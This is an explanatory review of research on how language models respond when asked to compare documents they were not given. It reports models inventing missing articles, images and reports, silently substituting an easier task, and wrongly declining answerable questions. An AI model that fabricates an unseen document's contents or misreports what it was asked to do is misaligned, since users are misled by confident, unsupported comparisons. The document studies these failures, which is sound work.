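# Whether language models use the documents they are given when asked to compare

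## What a comparison between documents requires

A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns learned from a large body of writing. People use these models to compare a new study with earlier ones, a contract with its previous version, or a proposal with existing rules. Such a comparison requires both texts, but a model given only one of them can still write a fluent comparison, and a reader may not be able to tell that the other text was missing.

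Suppose a researcher is drafting a policy for companies that develop AI systems, and her draft requires an outside audit every twelve months. She pastes it into a chat and asks the model how the draft differs from a published report, which she names by title but does not attach. The model's reply includes the sentence "the draft is stricter on audits than the report".

### Three claims in one sentence

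That sentence makes one claim about the draft (it contains an audit requirement of a certain strength), one about the report (it contains a requirement of some other strength), and one about how the two relate. Someone who reads only the draft can check only the first claim. The draft doesn't include the report's position on audits, so the reader has nothing to compare the twelve months with.

A model can also misstate how two documents relate even when it has read both correctly. Suppose the report recommends an outside audit every two years and gives auditors access to the company's AI systems, while the draft calls for more frequent audits but gives auditors access only to paperwork. The draft is stricter on frequency and laxer on access, so calling it "stricter" has no definite meaning unless the model specifies which of the two it is comparing.

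*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for whether a text supports a statement, and later work on retrieval and citation has built on it. A set of passages P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". The listener must first be able to interpret s. They can't interpret "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when, and "stricter" is similarly unclear without knowing what is being compared.

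P may consist of several parts that the listener combines by reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support the statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. If any one running time is missing, the other two do not support the total. Similarly, P supports a comparative claim, meaning a statement that relates two documents, only if it includes a passage from each.

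### What the model has to work with

The context is the text a model is given for the current request. It includes the researcher's question, the pasted draft, any attached files and anything a search system has fetched. This fetching is called retrieval. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, describe retrieval as supplying snippets or longer text just before the model answers.

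Training memory is what the model can reproduce from its training with no document supplied. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes a corresponding distinction between models that rely on their parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and models that use outside sources such as search engines. It focuses on facts about very rare entities, because tests built on well-known facts can hide how often models err. The same caution applies to documents, because a model may be able to reproduce much of a report that hundreds of articles have quoted but nothing from an obscure one.

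The researcher's request can therefore arise in four situations.

If she attaches both documents, the context contains everything needed for the sentence about audits, though the model can still misread a passage or combine two passages incorrectly.

If a user asks a model to compare a draft with a famous report but attaches only the draft, the model may recall part of the report. She can check its claims about the draft against the attached text, but she can't inspect the recollection behind its claims about the report. That recollection might be accurate, or it might come from an earlier edition or a journalist's summary.

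If the report is obscure, or appeared after the model's training ended, the model has only a title, a topic and a general sense of what such reports contain, so anything specific it writes about the report's audit recommendation is a guess.

In the remaining case, the model has only an abstract or a search snippet of the report. If the abstract mentions "regular independent audits", the model can tell that the report deals with audits, but not whether "regular" means every six months or every three years. Joren and colleagues call the context for a question sufficient if the information in it yields a plausible answer. Context is insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In their example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas.

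This definition applies to the question and the context as a pair, so the same abstract can be enough to answer "does the report cover audits?" but not "is the draft stricter?". It can also be applied without knowing the right answer, so the researcher can see that her request lacks material without having opened the report.

A little text may also make a model more likely to answer. When Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But the models also answered wrongly in many cases where it did not, and the researchers suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

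### A lucky guess

A model with no information about the report's contents might write that the draft is stricter on audits. If the report recommends an audit only every two years, the claim is true of audit frequency, but it is unsupported. The model had only the draft, the report's title and its training to go on, and nothing in them would have led it to write anything different if the report had recommended an audit every six months.

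Such hits should be fairly common, because a comparison has few possible outcomes, such as stricter, laxer or about the same. If most new drafts tighten older recommendations, "stricter" is likely to be right even when the model has read none of them. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but also list chance as a cause. A guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right, and their example of a question with limited choices is a comparison of which of two bands has more members.

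*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes two standards that give different results for a lucky guess. Under reference faithfulness, an answer counts as hallucinated if the reference fails to support even one of its claims. Under factual correctness, it counts as hallucinated only if one of its claims contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false. With the draft as the only reference, the lucky sentence fails on faithfulness because the draft doesn't support it, but passes on correctness because it is true and the draft doesn't contradict it.

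The right standard depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues study short factual questions, where a true detail beyond the reference answer does no harm and a strict labeler wrongly penalizes it. They exempt tasks that supply evidence, where the answer is often meant to be faithful to that evidence. The researcher's request is one of these tasks, because she wants to know how two particular texts relate and will probably repeat the answer to someone who can check the report.

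The choice between correctness and faithfulness matters when checking such answers. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared automated judges against those labels. Agreement improved for most combinations of judge and answering model when the judge was told to assess correctness rather than faithfulness. So a checker told to assess only whether a comparison is true will pass a lucky guess, and its results won't show whether the model had the report.

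An answer can also be true but contradict the document. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of test cases for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" contradicts the passage, even though the answer is correct. When the researcher does attach the report, the comparison has to follow the report as written, including any mistakes.

### Why the wording does not help

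"The draft is stricter than the report on audits" reads the same in all four situations, and a citation after it would not show which one produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document containing that fact. The model could produce this same output by taking the answer from the document, or by recalling it from training and then finding a document that agrees. They call the second process post-rationalization.

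Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A reader can verify the first two conditions by checking the documents. Testing the third requires an experiment, such as changing a fact in the document or swapping the document for another and seeing whether the answer changes. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The work dates from 2024 and is weak evidence of the rate in current models, but the argument about identical outputs does not depend on the model.

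Tone is no better a guide, because models often state factual errors in an authoritative voice, as Yona and colleagues note. Hedging would help only if it varied with the model's chance of being right on each point. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader pick out the wrong answers. Yona and colleagues find that published results for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. Those scores are well above chance but still leave many confident errors, and they suggest that a model may be unable to tell a real recollection of the report from a plausible invention.

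In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to use only a model's explanation to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, but the finding is at least as much about readers as about models. Readers would presumably also put too much trust in a detailed page on how the draft differs from an unseen report.

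The researcher also knows her own draft, so she will recognize the model's account of it as accurate and may wrongly extend that trust to its account of the report. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 35 models and treats extracting facts from a document and declining to invent absent ones as capabilities that can vary independently. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, scored above 90% on extraction but fabricated answers to nearly half of the questions about things not in the source material.

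Newer models can also mix accurate reporting with unsupported claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 working session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 presented accurate tables from an experiment's result files but, in the same responses, made three unsupported claims about the paper's structure. The paper's author became suspicious because the model's account was inconsistent, and confirmed the problem by checking the source documents. This single incident doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

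### What an adequate reply contains

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, say a model working with a long document should answer and point to the evidence if it finds the information. If it does not, it should abstain, which means clearly saying that the material does not allow an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, also count it as abstention when a model answers part of a request and identifies the part it cannot answer. They separate questions that have no agreed answer from questions whose context lacks a key detail. The missing report is an example of the second kind, and attaching it would fix the request.

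*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, treats it as a spectrum but excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question. A summary of the draft, given in place of the comparison, would not count as abstention, because the researcher might never notice that the report was missing. The opposite error is false abstention, in which the model declines to answer although the context contains the answer.

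For the sentence about audits, the adequate replies look roughly like this.

| What the model has of the report | An adequate reply |
|---|---|
| The full text | Quotes the twelve-month rule from the draft and the two-year recommendation from the report, and concludes that the draft is stricter on frequency. |
| Training memory only | Quotes the draft, notes that the report is not attached, gives the two-year figure as a recollection that needs checking, and makes the comparison conditional on it. |
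| Nothing beyond the title | Quotes the draft, states that it cannot make the comparison, and asks for the report or its section on audits. |
| An abstract or snippet | Quotes the draft and the phrase "regular independent audits", and explains that the abstract gives no interval, so the question of strictness stays open. |

The quotations help the researcher more than the model's own assurance would. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI-generated answers against retrieved passages reached about the same quality as people who had the full document, and they worked faster. People who received a model-written explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on it too heavily and were less accurate as a result.

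Three of these replies depend on whether the report is in the context, in full or in part, which the model or a simple program around it can check. The reply from training memory is harder to get right because the model must judge whether its two-year figure is a recollection or a guess. The results that Yona and colleagues collected give reason to doubt that it can do so reliably.

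## What models do when one document is missing

A model could check whether the report is in its context before comparing anything. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them requests that refer to a document but leaving the document out. The test closest to the policy researcher's situation is part of FAITHQA, a collection of 20,068 questions that Hao, Yu and You introduced in *Beyond Facts* (2025).

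### Three articles requested, two supplied

Hao and colleagues built the comparison questions from 200 news reports on culture, health, history and technology. They paired each question with three reports on the same topic, then removed one at random. A good response would either ask for the missing report or decline to go on without it.

Some requests were for a summary and comparison of the three articles. Others were about relationships between them, such as how the first article contradicts the second and draws support from the third. If the third article is missing, a model can use that wording and the first article to infer roughly what the third would have to argue. In one published example, GPT-4o summarized the two articles it had, wrote a summary of the missing one, and concluded that the missing article's arguments supported the first.

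The table gives the share of responses that counted as perfect, from a random sample of 150 questions per category.

| Model | Relationships between articles | Summary and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 11% |

The ranking means little. With 150 questions, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and across all six FAITHQA tasks GPT-4o's perfect rate did not differ significantly from any other model's. The low rates are more informative, since no model reached 25% on either task. But the models are from 2024, and the test left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, so the results don't give a rate for current systems.

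### What a perfect response means

It is tempting to read the table as showing that GPT-4o invented an article in 88% of relationship answers. The scoring doesn't support that.

A response is perfect if its Constraint Score is 10 out of 10. GPT-4o breaks the request into requirements, gives each a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to importance, and checks which ones the response meets. The score is ten times the weight of the requirements met, divided by the total weight, so a response that fails any requirement is not perfect. For example, if a request has four requirements of weight 3 and one of weight 2, the total weight is 14, and a response that fails one of the weight-3 requirements scores 10 × 11/14, or about 7.9.

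The example also shows how an average score can hide a missing document. On the summary task, the models averaged between 6.1 and 7.9 out of 10, but no model gave perfect responses more than 11% of the time. An answer that describes the two supplied articles well meets most of the requirements.

An appendix sorts the faults by type. Inventing a third article accounts for 50% to 95% of them, depending on the model and topic. The rest are failures to make clear that only two articles were provided, and other errors. These shares add up to 100% for each model and topic, with none left for perfect responses, so they presumably describe only faulty answers. A note beside them indicates that the main results count only inventions as hallucinations, which doesn't fit the definition of a perfect score. The study is good evidence that invention was the most common failure, but it doesn't establish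 how often models invented an article across all answers.

GPT-4o also scored the answers, including its own. People checked 1,000 of its scores, but only from tasks in which no document was missing. When Claude 3 rescored 500 examples, the models ranked in much the same order (a correlation of 0.93). This is some evidence that GPT-4o did not favor its own answers, but it doesn't show that either scorer reliably recognizes an invented article.

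### Silent invention, labeled invention and a changed task

Hao and colleagues describe two ways a model invents content when an article is missing. It may write about the article as though it were there, or it may tell the reader that the article is hypothetical and then complete the analysis anyway.

The second form is less harmful to the policy researcher. If the reply begins by calling the report's audit rule hypothetical, she knows which half of the comparison to ignore. But she may leave out that label if she copies the conclusion into a memo. The reply also falls short of abstaining, because it still makes the comparison without the material to support it.

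Models also sometimes changed the task. In a third set of questions, the model had to judge how well a person's response answered a question, using an article as the reference, and the testers again removed one of the three items. When the question was missing, GPT-4o instead assessed how well the response summarized the article and gave a favorable verdict. A reader who skimmed the reply would probably mistake this for the evaluation they requested. Between 7% and 29% of responses on this task were perfect.

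Which item is missing seems to matter. Averaged over the four topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded perfectly in about 48% of cases when the person's response was missing, but in only 10% when the reference article was missing. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet also did better when the response was missing. A plausible reason is that a model has nothing to grade without a response, but can still produce a grade without the article. When a model is asked to compare a draft with a report it hasn't seen, the report is more like the reference article, since the draft alone gives the model plenty to write about. The samples are small, apparently about 15 answers for each model, topic and missing item, and the breakdown's caption seems to belong to a different task.

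Hao and colleagues suggest that models struggle to tell whether particular content is in a long, complicated input. This may explain many of the answers in which a model invents the missing article without saying so, but it can't explain those in which the model says the article is hypothetical and continues anyway.

### Images that nobody attached

More recent models have behaved similarly with images. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and satellite views. The researchers counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the missing picture without expressing doubt or acknowledging that it was missing.

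The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 judged the answers, and any answer it did not flag for uncertainty or for mentioning a missing image counted as a mirage. A refusal on other grounds could therefore have been counted as a mirage too.

The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342. When the question asked for the type of tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with microscopic details that fit its answer. Comparing the two answers reveals the invention, but someone using a single model couldn't make that comparison. The policy researcher could likewise ask two models about the audit rule in the unseen report. If they disagreed, at least one would be wrong, but agreement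 would be only weak evidence that they were right, since both might guess the most typical rule.

The wording around the question made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is presumably meant to keep answers tied to the image, but it also implies that there is an image.

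Telling the models that a file was attached had a similar effect. The models acknowledged a missing image more often in ordinary chat products than through the programming interfaces developers use, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed much of that advantage. This is worrying for any software that announces attachments automatically, because an upload can fail after the software has counted it.

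All of these results concern images, and Asadi and colleagues limit their claims to systems that handle images together with text. Applying the results to a missing report is an inference that calls for caution. They attribute mirages to joint training on images and text, in which a model may learn to answer from the question and ignore the picture. Comparing two text documents involves no second kind of input for the model to learn to ignore.

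The invented articles in FAITHQA still look much like mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains mirages in images by imputation, arguing that a model answers as if it had received the most likely version of the missing input. That explanation would also apply to text. So the Stanford results make it more likely that models newer than those in FAITHQA also invent missing documents, but they don't measure how often.

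### When the model is told to guess

A mirage might just be a guess presented as a description. To test this, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions with the images removed. In one condition, they did not mention the removal. In the other, they told the model that the image was gone and asked for its best guess.

Accuracy fell on all three sets when the prompt asked for a guess, but it should have stayed about the same if mirages were ordinary guesses. On the set that covered the most subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 categories, worse in five and equally well in two.

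Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in two ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it proceeds as though the image were there, it also draws on patterns in the test that people can't easily spot. They acknowledge that they did not examine the model's internal workings. Only the prompt that requested a guess also requested a reason, which might have affected the answers. Both prompts required exactly one answer choice, so neither allowed the model to abstain.

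The comparison covers only one model and only images. But if GPT-5.1's behavior is typical, removing the report and telling a model to guess would underestimate the most it can achieve without reading, because models do better when nobody mentions that the report is missing.

A model can answer more accurately by behaving as though it had the missing document, so accuracy does not prove that it read what it was given.

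### A short instruction

Telling a model that its material may have gaps can also reduce how much it makes up. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026), a pilot study, gave models a short text and a three-part question. The text usually covered only one or two of the parts. In one case, the user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. The text covers the first and third parts but not what the payment buys. A model might still answer that healthcare is free for the whole family.

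The study had 30 such cases, and each model answered every case five times. A judge model then assessed each part of each answer separately. This helps with comparisons because an answer can describe the policy draft accurately but invent what the report says, and a single score would combine the two.

In the first condition, the prompt supplied the text as reference material but gave no rule for using it. In the second, Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question it did not cover. The table shows the results. The first judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also one of the two models tested, so it judged its own answers. The second judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

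| Model and condition | Unsupported claims on uncovered parts, first judge | The same, second judge | Covered parts left unanswered, first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 71% | 85% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instruction added | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 90% | 93% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction added | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The instruction made Llama 3.1 8B withhold 7% of the answers that the text did contain, an error called false abstention. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such effect, though its scores were so close to perfect that harder cases might reveal one.

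A claim could be true and still count as unsupported, so the figures of 71% and 90% are not error rates. The models probably knew something about British visas and university fees from training, so the pilot mixes parts they could answer from memory with parts where they could only guess.

The drop is large enough that a different judge would still find it. It is less certain that the result generalizes, because one person wrote the cases and scoring rules and did the hand checks, and the pilot tested only two fairly small models. Mohammadi cites similar work by Yohanes Setiawan on small models, in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A press summary that misstates the report's audit rule might therefore mislead a model even when it has been told to abstain.

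Both studies used an instruction to rely on the supplied material, but invention almost disappeared in the pilot and rose in the image study. The wording is the most likely explanation. The pilot's instruction specified what to do if the material did not cover part of the question, while the instruction about visual evidence was worded as if the evidence were there. The two studies also used different models and inputs, and neither compared the two wordings directly, so this explanation remains untested. Still, the policy researcher would do better to write "if the report is not attached, tell me so" than "base your answer on the attached report".

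Even after the instruction, the models sometimes made the subtler error of overstating the text, for example by turning a score that most programs require into the score that an applicant needs. The first judge found added claims, including these overstatements, in 2% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the second judge found them in 17% and 19%. Hand labeling showed that people also find these cases hard to classify.

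Small changes like this matter in a comparison. Suppose the report recommends that most companies commission an audit every twelve months, while the draft requires all companies to do so. If the model drops "most", the main difference between the two documents disappears.

### Finding facts and holding back

A model that reads documents accurately may still fail to notice when something isn't in them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* tested the two skills separately, using documents that a program had generated from a database of made-up facts. Some questions asked for facts in the documents. Others asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Because the facts were fictional, a model could not have learned the answers in training, so the setup resembles the case in which the report is missing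 and the model has no knowledge of it.

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts about equally well (91.5% and 90.2% of answers correct), but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the questions that had no answer, while Llama did so for 49.5%. A test that covered only facts in the documents would give the two models nearly the same score.

A model's size did not reliably predict how often it fabricated. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the one with 405 billion parameters fabricated 26.5% of the time and the one with 8 billion 40%, while the one with 70 billion fabricated most often. Other model families had low rates at several sizes. The study suggests that specific training teaches models not to fabricate, though it did not examine how the developers had trained their models.

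Most models fabricated answers more often when given longer inputs. With about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), the best model fabricated answers 1.2% of the time and the median model about 25%. At 128,000 tokens, the best rate was 3.2%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated answers at least 10% of the time, and GLM 4.6 rose from 7% on the shortest inputs to almost 70%. If comparisons follow the same pattern, attaching several long reports could make a model less likely to notice that one is missing.

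These figures use each model's most favorable settings, and a program scored the answers without using another model as a judge. The study tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, around the end of 2025. Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, ran the study, and nobody has independently replicated it.

### Names that refer to nothing

A user may also ask about a document that doesn't exist, perhaps because an earlier answer invented its title. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) studied a simpler version of this problem with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. One name they kept was "Methods in Intelligent Human", a supposed conference. Any information a model gives about such a name counts as a hallucination.

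The error rate depended on how the question was asked. Six models wrongly treated invented names as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. The gap was wider for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At its low reasoning setting, it was wrong on 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but on 73% when asked about a place connected with the term.

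Asking "how does my draft differ from the report?" assumes that the model can read the report, just as asking what something means or where it happened assumes that it exists. It may help to ask first whether the report is in the context, and only then ask for the comparison. Jung and Gonen did not test this with documents, but their results and the Stanford results on attachments both suggest that it could help.

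Jung and Gonen examined 64 answers in which models had admitted they didn't know, and found that about 17% still contained false or invented information about related subjects. A model could similarly say that the report is unavailable and then make unsupported claims about what "similar reports" recommend.

Some models may also abstain often because they are cautious about everything. Several of the models that did best on invented names also declined more questions about common, real names. A test of restraint therefore also needs questions that the model should answer.

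The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier and answered without searching the web. Jung and Gonen note that current chat products often do search, and that an empty result helps them abstain. This would help when a title is invented, but less when a real report exists only on the policy researcher's own computer, since its absence online doesn't show that it is fictitious.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, appears in three of the studies, with very different results. It hallucinated about 7% of the time on PhantomBench, fabricated about 40% of the time on unanswerable questions about fictional documents, and made claims on 90% of the uncovered parts in Mohammadi's pilot. The studies count different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the spread suggests that how often a model makes unsupported claims depends heavily on the subject. A model can draw on plenty of plausible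 material when asked about visa rules or tuition fees, but on very little when asked about a made-up name. Audit recommendations in AI policy are probably closer to visa rules and tuition fees.

### Models of late 2026

FAITHQA's three-article test is the closest match to the policy researcher's request, but the models it covered are at least two generations old. A brief search found no study that repeats the test on models from late 2026.

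*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports the closest test on a current model. The test gave OpenAI's Astra research questions that an earlier paper had answered, along with a list of papers that left that one out. Astra described the question as already studied in 45% of cases, hedged in 12% and called it open in 42%. When it had to answer yes or no, it answered yes 68% of the time. When the list included the answering paper, Astra identified every question as studied.

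Astra does not seem to have been guessing. On questions that were open, with only loosely related papers on the list, it answered yes just 5% of the time. The gap between 5% and 68% suggests that it often recalled relevant work from training when the document was missing, though its recall was patchy. In the 42% of cases where Astra called a studied question open, the list gave no grounds for that conclusion, because a paper's absence from the list doesn't show that nobody has done the work.

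The test omits one paper from a list and, unlike FAITHQA, gives no visible sign that anything is missing. When a request mentions three articles but includes only two, a model could detect the mismatch by counting. Astra's results therefore don't show whether it would notice that one of three requested articles was missing.

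## Why models fill in a document they have not seen

A model may write about a report it was not given because of its training, how its developers score it, the form of the request, or the fame of the report. Research on training combines proofs with experiments on images, and research on scoring is mostly argument. Research on the form of requests and on famous names is experimental, but none of the experiments tested models on comparing two documents.

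### What it costs to ignore a document

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. A common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0 bits if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, and 1 bit if it gave 50%.

Suppose the training examples include many questions about which of two attached reports is stricter, and the newer report is stricter in 90% of them. A model that reads both reports correctly can approach a loss of zero. A model that ignores them does best by always giving "the newer report is stricter" a probability of 90%. Its loss is then 0.15 bits when the newer report is stricter and 3.32 bits when it isn't, an average of 0.47 bits per question. If each report were equally likely to be stricter, the average loss from ignoring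 them would be 1 bit. If the newer report were stricter 99% of the time, it would be only 0.08 bits, so learning to read the reports would reduce the loss very little.

The first of two propositions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* puts this in general form for images. Call the question Q, the image V and the answer A. The best model that uses the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both the question and the image. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The difference between them is

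H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer for someone who already has the question.

The proof doesn't rely on any property of images, so it applies equally to a report. But it compares the best possible model of each kind and doesn't show which kind training produces. Enough training should close even a gap of 0.47 bits by making the model read. The study's hypothesis is that the gap might persist because the language part of an image model is already highly trained, so it can account for many answers early on, which leaves little error for the image part to learn from. This hypothesis has no obvious counterpart when both documents are text.

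In an exploratory check, the study also tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with and without the images. If the proposition explains mirages, models should answer without the image most often when the image adds little. The averages fit this prediction. On a set of difficult medical questions, the image raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and models gave a substantive answer without it 80% of the time. On questions about scanned documents, the image raised accuracy from 12% to 89%, and models gave a substantive answer without it 39% of the time.

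However, the pattern nearly disappeared within multiple-choice questions and within open-ended questions, so it may mostly arise because multiple-choice questions encourage models to answer. Still, in 39% of cases the models answered a question about a particular document they didn't have, even though that document contained nearly all the information needed to answer it.

### A situation that training leaves out

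The second proposition is that a model trained only on questions with their proper images is not trained to decline when the image is missing or wrong. The training loss is the same no matter how the model would respond in those cases.

That much follows from the definition of the loss. The study's imputation account adds the supposition that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for that question. It then approximates this average by the answer for the single most likely image.

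Averaging over possible inputs can give quite different results from picking the most likely one. Suppose 60% of reports like the one the policy researcher named recommend an audit every two years, and 40% recommend one every six months. Her draft requires an audit every twelve months. A model that averages would give "the draft is stricter" a probability of 60%, and its reply could reflect that doubt. A model that fills in the most likely report would give it a probability near 100%. Picking the most likely report approximates averaging well only when one possibility dominates, so the account doesn't settle whether a model retains any sign that it is guessing.

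It is also unclear how often models construct the missing input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open image models and found that the classifiers could identify responses associated with mirages. Differences between the test sets are consistent with two processes. In one, the model behaves as though the unsupported image content were present internally. In the other, it answers from patterns in text without using its representation of the image, so it is not really constructing the missing input.

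A model might even invent the details after choosing its answer. Asadi and colleagues observed that models without an image often describe one that would support the answer they chose. A model comparing documents might likewise choose "stricter" first and then attribute a two-year audit rule to the missing report to justify it.

The imputation account also predicts what models invent. People collect images that show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question tends to show disease. Text may have a similar bias, though this is conjecture. People seldom write an article to report that two documents agree, so a model trained on comparisons of documents might describe differences between the draft and the unseen report even if the draft had copied the report.

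Training on text probably does include some cases of missing inputs. Developers may well train models on conversations in which someone forgot an attachment, which would help. But ordinary writing also contains many comparisons without the documents they compare. A news article about how a new report differs from the last one rarely reprints either, so a model that learns to continue such articles practices writing comparisons without seeing the sources. If that practice carries over to users' requests, training on text would contribute to the problem. No experiment described here separates these effects.

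### Training a model to decline

If missing examples cause mirages, adding them should reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested this. The main training set paired each of 3,000 questions with four inputs: the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. For the last three, the target response was that the model could not answer from that image. In an earlier training stage, the part of the model that links images to language learned to match questions with the right images.

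Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the share of blank and wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. This is experimental evidence that training affects the behavior. A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is more informative about the cause because it varied only the examples.

| Training examples | Mirages on blank and wrong images | False abstention on right images |
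|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Right images and blanks | 61.1% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions to decline | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Right images, blanks and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Training on right images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, while raising accuracy on valid questions from 49.0% to 56.2%. This is expected if ordinary training examples teach a model to always answer. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages on blanks but left the rate at 91.6% on each kind of wrong image. The model had learned to decline blanks without learning to check whether its input was suitable.

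Training a model to decline unanswerable questions about images that were present didn't help much either. The model in the fourth row had this training and still produced mirages 77.3% of the time when the image was blank or wrong. If text models behave similarly, teaching a model to say that a report doesn't mention audits may not teach it to notice that the report is missing.

Training also increased false abstentions, in which the model declines a question despite having the right image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined 2.6% of such questions before training and 3.5% to 25.0% afterward, across four runs that differed only in their random starting point. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

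Wrong images from the same subject area remained difficult. Averaged over the four Qwen runs, mirages on blanks fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, but mirages on these similar images fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. Similarly, a model that reliably notices an empty attachment might still miss that someone has attached last year's edition of a report, which looks right and covers the same topics.

Instructions worked less well than training in this study. Telling the untrained Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0%, but it then wrongly declined 38.0% of valid questions. Asking it to judge first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8% but raised false abstention to 71.4%. Asking a model first whether the report is present could also make it decline valid requests, but it should do so less often, since finding an attached report is much easier than judging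 whether an X-ray can answer a question.

An automated judge counted the mirages, and human labelers agreed with only about 60% of the ones it flagged, so the rates are probably too high both before and after training. The main test also used the same kinds of blank and wrong inputs as the training. On MMStar, an outside set of questions for which the researchers built the wrong images differently, mirages still fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. All of this work is on images, and it is not known whether the same training would stop a model from inventing reports.

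### How scoring rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make things up partly because of how developers grade them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its first stage of training. This minimum applies to models whose probabilities match real frequencies. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it would be a poor model of its training text.

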